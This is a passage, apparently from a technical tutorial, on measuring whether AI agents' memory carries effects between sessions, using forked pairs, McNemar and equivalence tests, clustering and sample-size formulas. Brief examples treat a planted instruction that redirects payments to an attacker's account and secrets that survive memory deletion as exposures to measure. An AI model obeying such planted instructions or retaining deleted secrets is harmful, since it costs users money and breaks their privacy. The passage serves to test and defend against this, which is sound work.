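The scores suggested that earlier runs were affecting later ones. On one dataset, the team had six groups of repeated runs, three with two runs and three with three. Runs within a group used the same code, number of questions and random seed. In all six groups, the score rose with every run. If order made no difference, the chance of this would be (1/2)³ × (1/6)³ = 1/1,728, or about 0.06%. Clearing the traces between runs lowered the score on one dataset from 29.5% to 22.8%.

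Son and colleagues turned this and three other faults into conditions for a valid test of memory:

| Condition | What had gone wrong | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The component ran | The store saved traces that nothing read, so both arms ran without memory | Count each use of the component and require a count above zero |
| The runs were independent | Traces from earlier runs were still in the store | Search the store with the test questions before each run |
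| Only memory differed between the arms | The off switch also changed where the program ran and which evidence it used | Compare the requests from the two arms, which should differ in exactly one field, and vary which arm runs first |
| The effect exceeds random variation | Differences that looked real were smaller than the spread between repeated runs | Measure the spread with replicates, not by resampling a single run |

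A trace cannot raise a score if nothing reads it, so the unread store and the rising scores presumably come from different versions of the software.

The third fault caused the largest false result. The researchers had repaired the code that reads the chosen letter in one arm but not in the other, so memory seemed to raise accuracy by 37 percentage points on one set of multiple-choice questions. With the same code in both arms, the difference was 1 point.

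Eight new pairs of experiments followed, with up to 100 questions in each arm and the traces cleared before every run. Accuracy was 1.5 points higher with memory (95% interval −1.1 to 4.6), so there was no clear benefit.

Even this corrected result has a flaw. The arm with memory ran first in all eight pairs, and the serving system became about 3.5 times slower over the several days of testing. The slowdown probably had little effect on the comparison, because the two arms of each pair ran at nearly the same speed. But the system failed on 20 questions without memory and on only one with it, and each failure scored zero. When the researchers excluded every question that either arm had failed, the gain shrank from 1.5 points to 0.3. They cannot tell whether memory, the order of the arms or the time of day caused the extra failures.

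A ninth pair shows how much this can distort a result. A server outage near the end of the run without memory caused 17 questions to fail, compared with 1 in the run with memory. Memory appeared to add 7.1 points, but the difference was −0.6 without the failed questions. The researchers had left this pair out of the average because its questions overlapped with those of three other pairs. Including it would have made the interval 0.1 to 6.5 points, so the outage would have made the apparent benefit of memory statistically significant.

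### Why a correct reset can leave nothing to measure

Each question in these datasets came with its own evidence and was unrelated to the others. Once the traces from earlier runs were gone, the store contained only reasoning about unrelated questions from the same run. Son and colleagues found that only 24% of the questions in the six datasets they checked were similar enough to an earlier question for the system to retrieve anything.

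Memory did not help with those questions either; the difference was −1.2 points (95% interval −7.3 to 4.6). Some of the matches were meaningless, because on two datasets about half or more came from instructions that every question shared. Memory could not have affected the remaining questions, so they serve as a control. The difference there was 0.9 points (interval −0.7 to 2.6), consistent with zero.

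The reset stopped the system from looking up its own old answers, but it also left almost nothing useful in memory. Son and colleagues conclude that when a test with independent questions shows an effect of memory, the effect is more likely to be an error than a real finding. They do not conclude that memory is useless, because it had little chance to help with their questions.

A carryover evaluation avoids the paradox if the exposure and the probe are related and the evaluator clears everything left from previous runs before the exposure. The evaluator then leaves memory alone until the probe, because a reset between the two would test whether the reset works instead of whether the exposure carries over.

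### Testing for carryover and testing a washout

To find out whether carryover exists, the evaluator compares the exposure with the neutral exposure and applies no washout before the probe. To find out whether a washout removes it, the evaluator needs the same two branches with the washout as well, which makes four arms. All the washouts can start from copies of the same two snapshots, one taken after the exposure and one after the neutral exposure. In this invented example, the assistant has also stored the user's preference for family-run hotels:

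| Washout before the probe | K picked after praise | K picked after neutral guide | Carryover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 10% | 12 points |
| Delete the entry about the document | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| Clear the store | 15% | 15% | 0 points |
| Restore the snapshot from before the document | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

Deleting the entry removes only a third of the carryover, perhaps because a summary still mentions K. Clearing the store removes all of it, but also erases the preference for family-run hotels, so K's share in the neutral branch rises from 10% to 15%, the same as in the cleared branch that had read the praise. An evaluator who compared that cleared branch with an uncleared neutral one would wrongly report 5 points of carryover.

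The row without a washout is the positive control, a case in which the experiment should find an effect. If carryover were zero there too, the zeros below it would not be evidence that the washouts worked. AfterDeleteBench has no arm in which agents received the secret and kept the record, as Saleh and colleagues acknowledge, so its recovery rate of two thirds after deletion does not show how much the deletion achieved. That rate can still serve as the positive control for their stronger method, which also rebuilds every summary that drew on the deleted record. The stronger method reduced recovery to zero, although it depended on a complete list of each summary's sources.

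Xie and colleagues built the positive control into their scoring. Each conversation has a second version in which small talk replaces the request to forget, and a system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it can recall that fact in the second version. This prevents a system that never stored the fact from passing.

Comparing an agent's behavior with memory kept and with memory reset, as in the robot experiment in *MemBodied*, tests only whether carryover exists, and it assumes that the reset works. If the reset silently fails, memory persists in both conditions and carryover appears to be zero.

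### Checks before and after each run

Before each run, the evaluator should search the store for the content of the exposure and the probe. Son and colleagues used the test questions themselves as search queries and treated any close match as contamination. If an agent has a legitimate history, some matches are harmless, so it is better to compare its whole state with the clean snapshot, file by file. This also catches paraphrases, task lists and history tables that a search for "chain K" would miss.

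An agent's own retrieval is not thorough enough to check that a reset worked. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked agents about 456 secrets after deleting the messages that stated them and ten further messages that a language model had picked out. With a store that retrieves single messages, the agents recovered 8% to 11% of the secrets, but the same models recovered 41% to 46% when given all the surviving related messages directly. An agent can therefore fail to answer while its memory still contains everything it needs, although these figures are not estimates of carryover because other messages in the conversation also implied each secret.

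Using a new memory store for each run can be safer than resetting an old one. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives every combination of model, condition and run its own memory, and runs each agent in a fresh container. The containers have network access, so runs that change the same outside service could still affect each other.

The next check is that the memory switch turns retrieval both on and off. Son and colleagues sent one request with memory enabled and one with it disabled, and required retrieval to appear in the first and not in the second. The request with memory enabled is needed because a store that someone forgot to connect would also return nothing when memory is disabled.

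The evaluator should then run a known exposure that the test must detect. For example, the user could tell the assistant an invented booking code in one session and ask for it in the next. The assistant should be able to give the code unless there was a washout between the sessions. This result confirms that storage, retrieval and scoring all work. Scoring can fail by itself. In some of Saleh and colleagues' runs, the scoring program read a different field from the one specified in the prompt, so it counted replies that contained the secret as failures.

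A shift of a few points in hotel choices is harder to detect than a booking code, however, so a second known exposure should resemble the one under test, such as a direct statement that the user always wants K. In Yao and colleagues' experiment with providers, every method, including no reset, would have passed a search of the replies for the withdrawn preference.

Finally, the evaluator should rerun unexposed replicates after the reset, half following an exposed run on the same system and half following a neutral run. If the assistant picks K more often after exposed runs, something is persisting through the reset. This is the comparison of AB with BB from Balaam's design, applied to the test setup instead of the agent. The scores of successive replicates also should not rise or fall steadily.

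Variation between repeated runs can also reveal a faulty reset. Before Son and colleagues began clearing the traces, the standard deviation between runs was about 5 percentage points on two datasets. Afterwards, across four runs on each dataset, it was 0.3 and 0.7 points. After a later repair to the serving system, all four runs on each dataset gave identical scores. The earlier figures came from groups of only two to four runs, but so large a drop suggests that much of the apparent random variation was carryover from one run to the next.

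## Estimating carryover and testing for its absence

The estimated carryover in the hotel experiment is 12 percentage points. The evaluator still has to work out how precise that estimate is and how easily chance could have produced it.

### The hotel data, step by step

Each of the 200 forked pairs scores +1 if the assistant picks K only after the praise, −1 if it picks K only after the neutral guide, and 0 if it picks K in both branches or in neither. There are 30 scores of +1, 6 of −1 and 164 of 0.

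- The mean score is (30 − 6)/200 = 0.12, or 12 points.
- The variance is the average squared score minus the squared mean: 36/200 − 0.12² = 0.1656.
- The standard error of the mean is √(0.1656/200) = 0.029, or 2.9 points.
- The 95% interval is 12 ± 1.96 × 2.9, or 6.4 to 17.6 points.

Treating the two sets of 200 runs as unrelated would give a standard error of 3.6 points. Pairing reduces the standard error because some snapshots favour K regardless of what the assistant reads, and subtracting one branch from the other removes that variation.

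McNemar's test uses only the 36 pairs in which the branches disagree. If the praise made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 6 or fewer heads in 36 fair tosses is 0.000035. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives an exact p-value of about 0.00007.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test and advised against the exact version because it is too cautious. In their calculations for up to 100 pairs with no true effect, its false positive rate never exceeded 3.7% at a nominal 5%. They recommended the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed and gives a p-value of about 0.00004 for the hotel data. The choice makes no practical difference here, but it can when the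 result is closer to the significance threshold. In one of their medical examples, with 16 changes in one direction and 6 in the other, the exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035. The evaluator should therefore choose the version before seeing the data.

### When several probes share a memory

These calculations assume that the 200 pairs are independent, which is reasonable if each one starts from its own snapshot. Suppose instead that the evaluator had only 50 snapshots and tested four hotel requests on each, every request on a separate fork. All four requests then depend on the same exposure session. If the assistant never stored the praise in that session, none of them can show carryover through memory. The results might look like this:

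| Number of snapshots | Requests where only the exposed branch picks K | Requests where only the neutral branch picks K |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 38 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are still 30 and 6, so the estimate is still 12 points. But 24 of the 30 favourable results come from six snapshots. If we calculate the standard error from the 50 snapshot averages, it rises from 2.9 to 5.2 points, and the 95% interval becomes roughly 2 to 22 points.

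The p-value changes even more. Suppose we swap the labels "praise" and "neutral" at random, for a whole snapshot at a time. About 4% of the possible swaps give a difference of at least 12 points in either direction, so the p-value is 0.04 instead of 0.00007.

The cluster bootstrap applies the same idea to estimates that have no convenient formula. With 50 snapshots, it works as follows:

1. Draw 50 snapshots at random from the original 50, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
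2. For each snapshot drawn, keep both branches and all four requests together.
3. Calculate carryover from this new set.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

The cluster to resample is the largest group of runs that share a history. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents on series of four to six linked sessions and resampled whole series. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) does the same for tasks, resampling whole templates rather than individual variants. Resampling snapshots does not cover every source of uncertainty. If every snapshot gets the same four hotel requests, the interval does not reflect how much results would vary with different requests.

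Clustering sometimes makes little difference. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals, it widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the ranking of models unchanged. But it can also change conclusions. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The benchmark was too small to separate four of the pairs reliably when he treated every question as independent, and six when he grouped the questions by subject.

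The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of clusters. Three clusters allow only ten different resamples, so *Commutator Memory* (2026) presents its three-cluster intervals as descriptive only. Rare outcomes can make the bootstrap unreliable even with more clusters. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had 20 clusters, but its p-value for harmful replies rose from 0.025 to 0.18 under the bootstrap. Some resamples contained hardly any variation in harmful replies, which made their standard errors unstable. Adding more memory stores, rather than more probes to the same few stores, would solve this problem.

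### A regression for longer sequences

A forked pair tests one exposure at one distance. If each copy of the assistant reads a series of documents and answers a hotel request at the end of every session, a regression can separate the effects of recent and older documents:

Yₜ = α + πₜ + τXₜ + λ₁Xₜ₋₁ + λ₂Xₜ₋₂ + … + u + ε

- Yₜ is 1 if the copy picks K in session t and 0 if it does not. Xₜ is 1 if the copy read the praise in that session and 0 if it read the neutral guide.
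- α has a separate value for each hotel request, because K may have ten hotels in Berlin and none in Lisbon.
- πₜ is the period effect, which covers anything that changes for all copies between sessions, such as a price cut.
- τ is the immediate effect of the praise in the session when the copy reads it.
- λ₁ is carryover from the previous session. It is the change in K's share if the copy read the praise instead of the guide one session earlier, with every other document the same. λ₂ is the equivalent for two sessions earlier, and the evaluator can add further terms.
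- u is the general tendency of one copy to pick K, and ε is random variation.

*Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (Koner, 2024) gives the classical version, with a single carryover term. Koner notes that in an AB/BA trial, differences within patients cannot give an unbiased estimate of carryover. The estimate has to compare different groups of patients, so variation between patients makes it imprecise. With agents, the evaluator can start every sequence from every snapshot, so u cancels out.

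Suppose K's share is 10% without any praise, τ is 20 points, λ₁ is 12 and λ₂ is 5. A copy that reads the guide in session 3 picks K in 22% of runs if it read the praise in session 2, in 15% if it read the praise in session 1, and in 27% if it read it in both. Sessions 1 and 2 don't have two sessions before them, so the evaluator should either leave them out of the analysis or start every copy with two neutral sessions.

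The evaluator must also decide where to stop adding terms. Jiang and Ding state this choice as an assumption that inputs older than a certain limit have no effect. They also assume that a given series of inputs has the same effect in every period, and they build both assumptions into the regression as restrictions on its coefficients. If these restrictions hold, random assignment is enough to make their standard errors valid, even when the rest of the regression describes the agent poorly.

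Both assumptions are doubtful for agents, whose memories can lie dormant and can work differently as they fill up. Randomisation reduces the error caused by omitting terms from the model. If the evaluator chooses each session's document by coin flip, older documents are unrelated to recent ones, so in an additive model omitting their terms adds noise but does not bias the estimate of λ₁. In a Williams square the order is fixed, and what the agent read three sessions ago is related to what it read one session ago, so the estimate of λ₁ can include part of an omitted effect.

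### Simple and complex carryover

The regression above assumes simple carryover, meaning λ₁ is the same whatever the agent reads next. Penn State notes that with two inputs, a simple model has two carryover parameters and a complex model has four. With four inputs, the counts are 4 and 16, respectively.

The wrong choice can give an answer that isn't true of any actual session. Suppose the praise adds 12 points if the next document is the neutral guide, but nothing if it is the same praise, because the memory system merges the two entries. In Balaam's design, with equal numbers in all four sequences, the simple regression averages the two cases and gives an estimate of 6 points. If we add a term for Xₜ × Xₜ₋₁, λ₁ becomes 12 and the coefficient on the new term becomes −12. Their sum, 0, is the carryover into a session with praise. For larger designs, Koner describes a compromise that gives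 each input one carryover effect on itself and another on all other inputs.

Whether carryover is simple also depends on the scale. Logistic regression, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, uses odds instead of percentages. A change from 10% to 22% multiplies the odds of picking K by about 2.5. If the praise multiplies the odds by the same amount when K's share starts at 30%, the share rises to 52%. Carryover that is simple on the odds scale therefore adds 12 percentage points in the first case and 22 in the second.

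Senn (1992), in *Is the ‘simple carry‐over’ model useful?*, argues that the usual models of carryover are unreasonable and give no guaranteed protection when carryover is substantial. His example is a trial of several doses of a drug with a curved dose response. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a dose of d units produces d/(d + 1) of the maximum effect, and that 1 unit remains in the body from the previous period. This residue raises the effect from 0% to 50% if the patient takes a placebo, but only from 90% to 91% if the patient takes 9 units. Because the response is curved, one carryover coefficient cannot describe both increases. Senn concludes that trialists should design trials so that they can defend the assumption of no important carryover, because no statistical model is a satisfactory substitute.

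Trialists need such a model to separate the effects of two drugs, because the patient starts taking the next drug while the last one is still wearing off. A forked pair removes most of that need. Both branches receive the same probe at the same distance, so the difference between them is the carryover for that probe and distance, however it combines with the rest of the input. An evaluator can measure carryover after 1, 10 and 40 sessions and report the three numbers.

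Senn's objection again applies in full when the evaluator makes a claim about an untested combination, such as a distance of 20 sessions, a different request or two exposures together. Suppose carryover is 12 points after 10 sessions and 6 points after 40. A straight line between the two gives 10 points after 20 sessions, but if the whole drop happened at session 15, the true figure is 6.

Avoiding assumptions about carryover reduces precision. In a comment on his essay *The nuisance parameter nuisance*, Senn (2012) describes a trial in which patients receive either two periods of placebo and then two of the drug, or the reverse. Compared with assuming no carryover, allowing for simple carryover multiplies the variance of the estimated drug effect by 1.1, and allowing for any form of carryover multiplies it by 6. Senn would rather accept some bias than recruit six times as many patients.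 An evaluator who wants to measure carryover cannot assume it is absent, but can often run more forks.

### Testing for carryover before choosing an analysis

Suppose an evaluator cannot fork the assistant, runs only the sequences AB and BA, and wants to know the immediate effect of the praise. In the earlier example, the praise added 20 points immediately and 12 points in the next session. The difference between praise and guide was 20 points in period 1 but only 8 points in period 2, because the copies that read the guide in period 2 had read the praise in period 1. The average of the two differences is 14 points.

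Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, give the general rule. Let τ be the immediate effect. Let δ be the carryover gap, defined as the average carryover from the control minus the average carryover from the treatment. Then:

- the period 1 difference estimates τ,
- the period 2 difference estimates τ + δ,
- the average of the two estimates τ + δ/2.

Here δ is 0 − 12 = −12 points, so the average is 20 − 6 = 14. Pooling the periods gives the right answer only if δ is zero, which means the two inputs must have equal carryover, though it need not be zero.

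Using period 1 alone avoids the bias but gives up the comparison within each patient. In 1965, the statistician James Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure for choosing between the two analyses. The trialist first tests for differential carryover, using a 10% threshold because the test is weak. The trialist then uses only period 1 if the result is significant and pools both periods otherwise.

For years this was standard practice. In *Testing Times*, Senn (2020) recalls that when he joined a pharmaceutical company in 1987, its programmers had automated the whole procedure. Two years later, Peter Freeman showed that it produces too many false positives. Senn illustrates the problem with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients each, in which the treatments did not differ and there was no carryover. Testing at the 5% level should give about 50 false positives. The pooled analysis alone gave 50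 and the period 1 analysis alone gave 53, but the two-stage procedure gave 91. The carryover test was significant in 99 trials, and in 48 of those the period 1 comparison was significant too.

This happens because both tests use the period 1 data. Suppose that, by chance, the AB group contains more patients who do well on any treatment. Their totals over both periods are higher, which looks like carryover, so the trialist uses only the period 1 data. But the same patients also distort the period 1 comparison. The imbalance would not have affected the within-patient comparison that the procedure discarded.

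The procedure can do much worse when there is a carryover gap. Liu and Zhang based their calculations on a survey experiment with 453 respondents, which compared support for spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". The procedure's 95% intervals contained the true effect 92.4% of the time with no carryover gap, but only 43.3% of the time with a gap of 0.19 on the three-point answer scale.

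The standard errors explain the drop in coverage. A gap of 0.19 shifts the pooled estimate by 0.095, nearly three times that estimate's standard error of 0.033. But the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.12, so the test usually misses a gap of this size and the analyst pools the data. A larger sample can reduce coverage further at first, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. In a second example, coverage fell to about 37% as the sample grew, and recovered only once the test detected the gap almost every time.

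Senn, D'Angelo and Potvin report in *Carry-over in cross-over trials in bioequivalence* that there is general agreement that such pre-testing is harmful in AB/BA trials, but no consensus about longer designs. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy* still applies it separately to each outcome, using period 1 alone for a calculation test and both periods for two other tests. Guo and Deng's advice to drop a non-significant carryover term and refit the model has the same weakness.

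### What still applies when carryover is the target

An evaluator measuring carryover reports the estimate and its interval whatever the p-value. The basic forked comparison avoids Freeman's problem because it has no second analysis to switch to.

The same problem arises if the evaluator uses other preliminary tests to choose the model. They might drop λ₂ because it is not significant and report λ₁ with an ordinary confidence interval, or pool several probes because a test found no significant difference between them. In both cases, the interval is calculated as if the model had been chosen before seeing the data. Keeping every planned term avoids this, even if some of the estimates are imprecise.

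The same risk applies when checking whether a reset worked. If unexposed runs differ clearly depending on what the system did before the reset, the evaluator has good reason to stop and find the fault. If they don't differ significantly, the reset may still have failed, and the check may have been too small to detect it.

### Showing that carryover is negligible

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no carryover. They may be equally compatible with a lot of it. Suppose the hotel experiment had only 20 pairs, with K picked only after the praise in three and only after the guide in one. The exact p-value is 0.63, but the 95% interval runs from about −9 to 29 points. (With so few disagreements, the simple formula for the interval is rough, and more accurate methods exist.)

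Researchers often overlook the difference between failing to detect carryover and showing that it is absent. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* reviewed 36 trials and found only six with any information to suggest that carryover was minimal. In four of those six, the information was a non-significant test, and such tests often have low power, according to the review. Kotawala makes the same point about leaderboards. If a benchmark is too small to separate two models, its results do not show that the models are equal.

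*One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) shows how misleading a single non-significant result can be. Renor compared a coding agent with and without a reminder of its last finding, which software inserted whenever it shortened the conversation. The reminder operated within a single long session, not between sessions, but the same statistical reasoning applies.

| Tasks | Solved with reminder | Solved without | Difference (95% interval) | Exact p |
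|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 48 | 29 | 25 | +8.3 points (−2.1 to 18.3) | 0.22 |
| Next 50 | 18 | 23 | −10.0 points (−20.2 to 0.7) | 0.125 |
| All 98 | 47 | 48 | −1.0 points (−8.3 to 6.3) | 1.0 |

None of the three results is significant, but they support different conclusions. After the first 48 tasks, a gain of 18 points was still plausible. Renor reports that the combined interval excludes gains above about 6 points and losses above about 8. Deciding whether effects within that range are small enough to ignore is a separate judgement, and he did not set a limit in advance.

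An equivalence test requires the evaluator to first set an equivalence margin, the largest carryover they would treat as negligible. The test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that carryover is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to rule this out in both directions.

Say the margin is 3 points and the evaluator tests whether clearing the memory store removes the influence of the praise. In 400 pairs, the assistant picks K only in the exposed branch 13 times and only in the neutral branch 11 times. Carryover is 0.5 points, with a standard error of 1.22. Two one-sided tests follow:

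- The estimate is 2.5 points below +3, or 2.04 standard errors (p = 0.02).
- It is 3.5 points above −3, or 2.86 standard errors (p = 0.002).

Both p-values are below 0.05, so the evaluator can conclude that carryover on this probe is smaller than 3 points. The evaluator could equivalently check that the 90% interval lies inside the margin. The level is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error rate. Regulators use this approach to decide whether two versions of a drug are equivalent. Under the ICH guideline, the 90% interval for the ratio of blood levels between the two versions must lie between 80% and 125%.

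The test for carryover and the test for equivalence can give any combination of results. With a margin of 3 points:

| Pairs | K only after praise, only after guide | 95% interval | 90% interval | Evidence of carryover? | Evidence that it is negligible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3, 1 | −9 to 29 | −6 to 26 | No | No |
| 400 | 13, 11 | −1.9 to 2.9 | −1.5 to 2.5 | No | Yes |
| 200 | 30, 6 | 6.4 to 17.6 | 7.3 to 16.7 | Yes | No |
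| 5,000 | 120, 60 | 0.7 to 1.7 | 0.8 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the experiment is too small to support either conclusion. In the last row, carryover is real but too small to matter to the evaluator.

### Choosing the margin

The margin should be based on the harm that carryover could cause. A simple estimate of that harm is the number of later decisions times the carryover times the cost of each changed decision. Suppose a company's assistant makes 10,000 hotel bookings a year after reading such documents, and each booking that shifts to K costs an extra $40. Carryover of 3 points would shift 300 bookings and cost $12,000. If the company would accept a loss of $4,000, the margin is 1 point.

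Now suppose the exposure is a planted instruction to send a payment to the wrong account, with 10,000 payments a year and a loss of $20,000 each time. Carryover of 3 points would cost $6 million a year. If the company would accept one such loss a year, the margin is 0.01 points, or one payment in 10,000. A margin that is sensible for hotel choices would be far too wide here. Only the upper limit matters, so the one-sided test against that limit is enough.

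With outcomes this rare, the experiment may record no wrong payments, and the simple formula would then give a standard error of zero. It is safer to use the 95% upper limit on the rate, which is about 3/n when an event never occurs in n independent runs. Zero wrong payments in 200 runs therefore rules out only rates above about 1.5%, 150 times the margin.

A noisy agent does not justify a wider margin, because random variation in its choices does not make a systematic push towards K less harmful. The evaluator should also choose the margin before seeing which margins the results would satisfy.

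Some published rules combine a required benefit with a limit on harm. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a study of agent memory management, set such a rule in advance for one of its methods. The method had to reduce harmful outcomes by at least 10 points, with p below 0.05, and task accuracy could not fall by more than 3 points. As worded, the accuracy condition applies only to the measured drop, so a small study could meet it by chance. Requiring the whole confidence interval for the change in accuracy to stay above −3 points would be stricter.

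Even a convincing equivalence test applies only to the average effect over the cases tested. If the praise makes some copies of the assistant favour K and others avoid it, the average could be zero even though many bookings change. The test also doesn't rule out carryover under a probe that retrieves the entry more reliably than the one the evaluator used.

### Several probes and a fixed plan

An evaluator who tries many probes will probably find carryover on one of them by chance. With 20 independent probes and no real carryover, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. Holm's method corrects for this. The evaluator compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Mishra and Mishra used this method when they tested whether outdated records in memory reduced an agent's success. For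 one memory system, success fell by 20 points with an uncorrected p-value of 0.013, but the drop was not significant after the correction.

A claim that carryover is negligible on all the probes requires every probe to pass its own equivalence test. Adding probes therefore doesn't increase the chance of a false claim, and each test can keep its 5% threshold. But a single failed test is enough to prevent the claim. If there is no carryover and each of ten independent probes has a 90% chance of passing, all ten pass only 35% of the time.

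These corrections work only if the evaluator decides in advance which comparisons count. The plan should specify the main probe and distance, the neutral exposure, the cluster, the margin, the number of runs and how to treat runs that crash. *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (2026) follows this pattern, with one main comparison and seven planned secondary ones with wider intervals. The researchers sealed all the model's answers before grading and did not replace any.

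Renor's study is a useful example because its log records when he made each decision. He fixed the final form of the main outcome only five minutes before saving the first results, and discloses this as a departure from the original plan. He decided on the extra 50 tasks after seeing the first result, but wrote down a separate analysis plan for them before running any. He also ran 23 unplanned tests. Five gave p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after correction.

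One of those five looked convincing at first but did not replicate. In the first batch of 16 tasks, the agent leaked its private reasoning into its output in six runs with the reminder and in none without it (p = 0.009). Renor wrote this down as a hypothesis before looking at the reminder results from the next 32 tasks, where the agent leaked its reasoning in five runs with the reminder and five without. He thinks the server software most likely caused the original difference.

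## How many runs are needed

An experiment's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, and most researchers aim for 80%. The number of runs needed to reach that power depends far more on the design for carryover than for a treatment's immediate effect.

### Why carryover is expensive to detect in AB/BA

Suppose n patients take treatment A and then B, and another n take B and then A. Apart from period and treatment effects, patient i's result in period t is sᵢ + εᵢₜ. Here sᵢ is the patient's general tendency to score high or low, with between-patient variance σb², and εᵢₜ is random variation from one period to the next, with within-patient variance σw².

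To estimate the treatment effect, the trialist subtracts each patient's second result from the first. The tendency sᵢ cancels, which leaves a variance of σw² + σw² = 2σw² per patient. The estimate is half the difference between the two groups' average results, so its variance is

¼ × (2σw²/n + 2σw²/n) = σw²/n

To estimate differential carryover, the trialist adds the two results instead. Now sᵢ counts twice, and each patient's total has a variance of 4σb² + 2σw². The estimate is the difference between the groups' average totals, with variance

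2 × (4σb² + 2σw²)/n = (8σb² + 4σw²)/n

If σb² and σw² are equal, the second variance is twelve times the first. Detecting carryover as large as the treatment effect would therefore require twelve times as many patients as detecting the treatment effect itself. Carryover half that size would require 48 times as many, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size.

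Trialists choose crossover designs because sᵢ cancels. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2024) shows that without carryover, a crossover trial needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many patients as a parallel trial that measures each patient once, where ρ is the correlation between a patient's two results. At ρ = 0.5, it needs a quarter as many. (Guo and Deng's figure of a third applies when the parallel trial also measures everyone twice.) A higher ρ reduces the number of patients needed to estimate the treatment effect but increases the number needed to estimate carryover.

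In the survey experiment on welfare spending, the standard errors were about 0.12 for the carryover gap and 0.033 for the pooled treatment effect, which implies a variance ratio of about 13, close to the factor of twelve. Liu and Zhang compare the carryover test with the treatment comparison that uses period 1 alone, which is less powerful than the pooled one. Even then, at 80% power, the smallest treatment effect the experiment could detect was 0.20 points on the three-point scale, while the smallest carryover gap was 0.34. Detecting a gap of 0.20 would take about 2.9 times as many respondents. They also cite Brown's 1980 worked example, in which the carryover test needed ten times the sample of a period 1 comparison to detect carryover large enough to seriously bias the treatment estimate.

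### What forking saves

In a forked pair, both branches start from the same snapshot, so sᵢ cancels from the carryover estimate too. The difference between branches has a variance of 2σw², and the average difference over n pairs has a variance of 2σw²/n.

An AB/BA experiment with 2n copies and a forked experiment with n pairs of branches both use 4n sessions. Each copy runs two sessions, and each branch runs an exposure session and a probe session. When σb² equals σw², forking reduces the variance of the carryover estimate from 12σw²/n to 2σw²/n. If agents differ greatly in what they already remember, so that σb² is ten times σw², forking reduces the variance from 84σw²/n to 2σw²/n.

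Forking does not remove variation in the carryover itself. If the praise for chain K sways the assistant when it starts from some snapshots but not others, the difference between branches will vary from snapshot to snapshot, and only using more snapshots can average that out.

### How many pairs to run

For a yes-or-no outcome, the evaluator needs two numbers: the carryover δ that the experiment should be able to detect, and the share ψ of discordant pairs, in which only one branch picks K. For McNemar's test at a two-sided 5% level and 80% power, the standard approximation is

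n = (1.96 √ψ + 0.84 √(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

The first square root describes the spread of the results if there is no carryover, and the second describes the spread if carryover is δ. For the hotel experiment's 12-point carryover and 18% discordant pairs, the formula gives 96 pairs, so the 200 in the example were more than enough. Detecting a 3-point carryover with 9% discordant pairs requires 783 pairs.

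If the neutral branch never takes the action the evaluator is counting, such as sending money to an attacker's account, then in every discordant pair only the other branch takes it. Carryover of 3 percentage points then means that only 3% of pairs are discordant, and about 260 pairs are enough to detect it.

An equivalence test has its own formula. If the margin is M and there is truly no carryover,

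n = (1.645 + 1.28)² ψ / M²

The 1.645 comes from the two one-sided 5% tests. Both must pass, so each can fail at most 10% of the time, which gives the 1.28. Showing that carryover is within 5 points takes 343 pairs if 10% are discordant. If true carryover is 2 points, still inside the margin, the number doubles to about 685.

The equivalence test in the previous example, with 400 pairs, 6% of them discordant, and a margin of 3 points, was too small. Even if clearing the memory store had removed all the carryover, the test would have had only a 58% chance of showing that. An 80% chance would have required 571 pairs.

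A pilot can provide an estimate of ψ. Pairs of neutral replicates show how often two branches disagree by chance, and a few exposed pairs show how much the exposure adds. These formulas are large-sample approximations and assume that each pair has its own snapshot. The exact version of McNemar's test needs somewhat more pairs.

Published run counts for agents come from the same kind of calculation, but a "run" can mean one attempt at a single task or an evaluation on hundreds of tasks. In the study of 60,000 coding-agent runs, Bjarnason and colleagues recommend 9 evaluations per agent to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference, for an agent of typical variability. Each evaluation covers all 500 tasks, so detecting a 1-point difference between two agents takes 36,000 task attempts. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) repeated a single coding task. Detecting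 the benefit of a model upgrade on that task would take about 21 runs of each version, and telling different agents apart would take 39 to 113. Neither calculation accounts for the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

### More tasks or more repeats

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, divide the variance of an average score into two parts. With n tasks and T runs of each, it is

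σ²(between tasks)/n + σ²(within tasks)/(nT)

For a fixed total of nT runs, the within-task part of the variance is constant. Only adding tasks can reduce the between-task part, σ²(between tasks)/n, however many times each task is repeated. In the paper's example, the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance and the budget is 400 runs. Using 100 tasks with 4 runs each gives a standard error 68% lower than using 10 tasks with 40 runs each. By the same formula, 400 tasks with one run each would reduce it by a further 47%.

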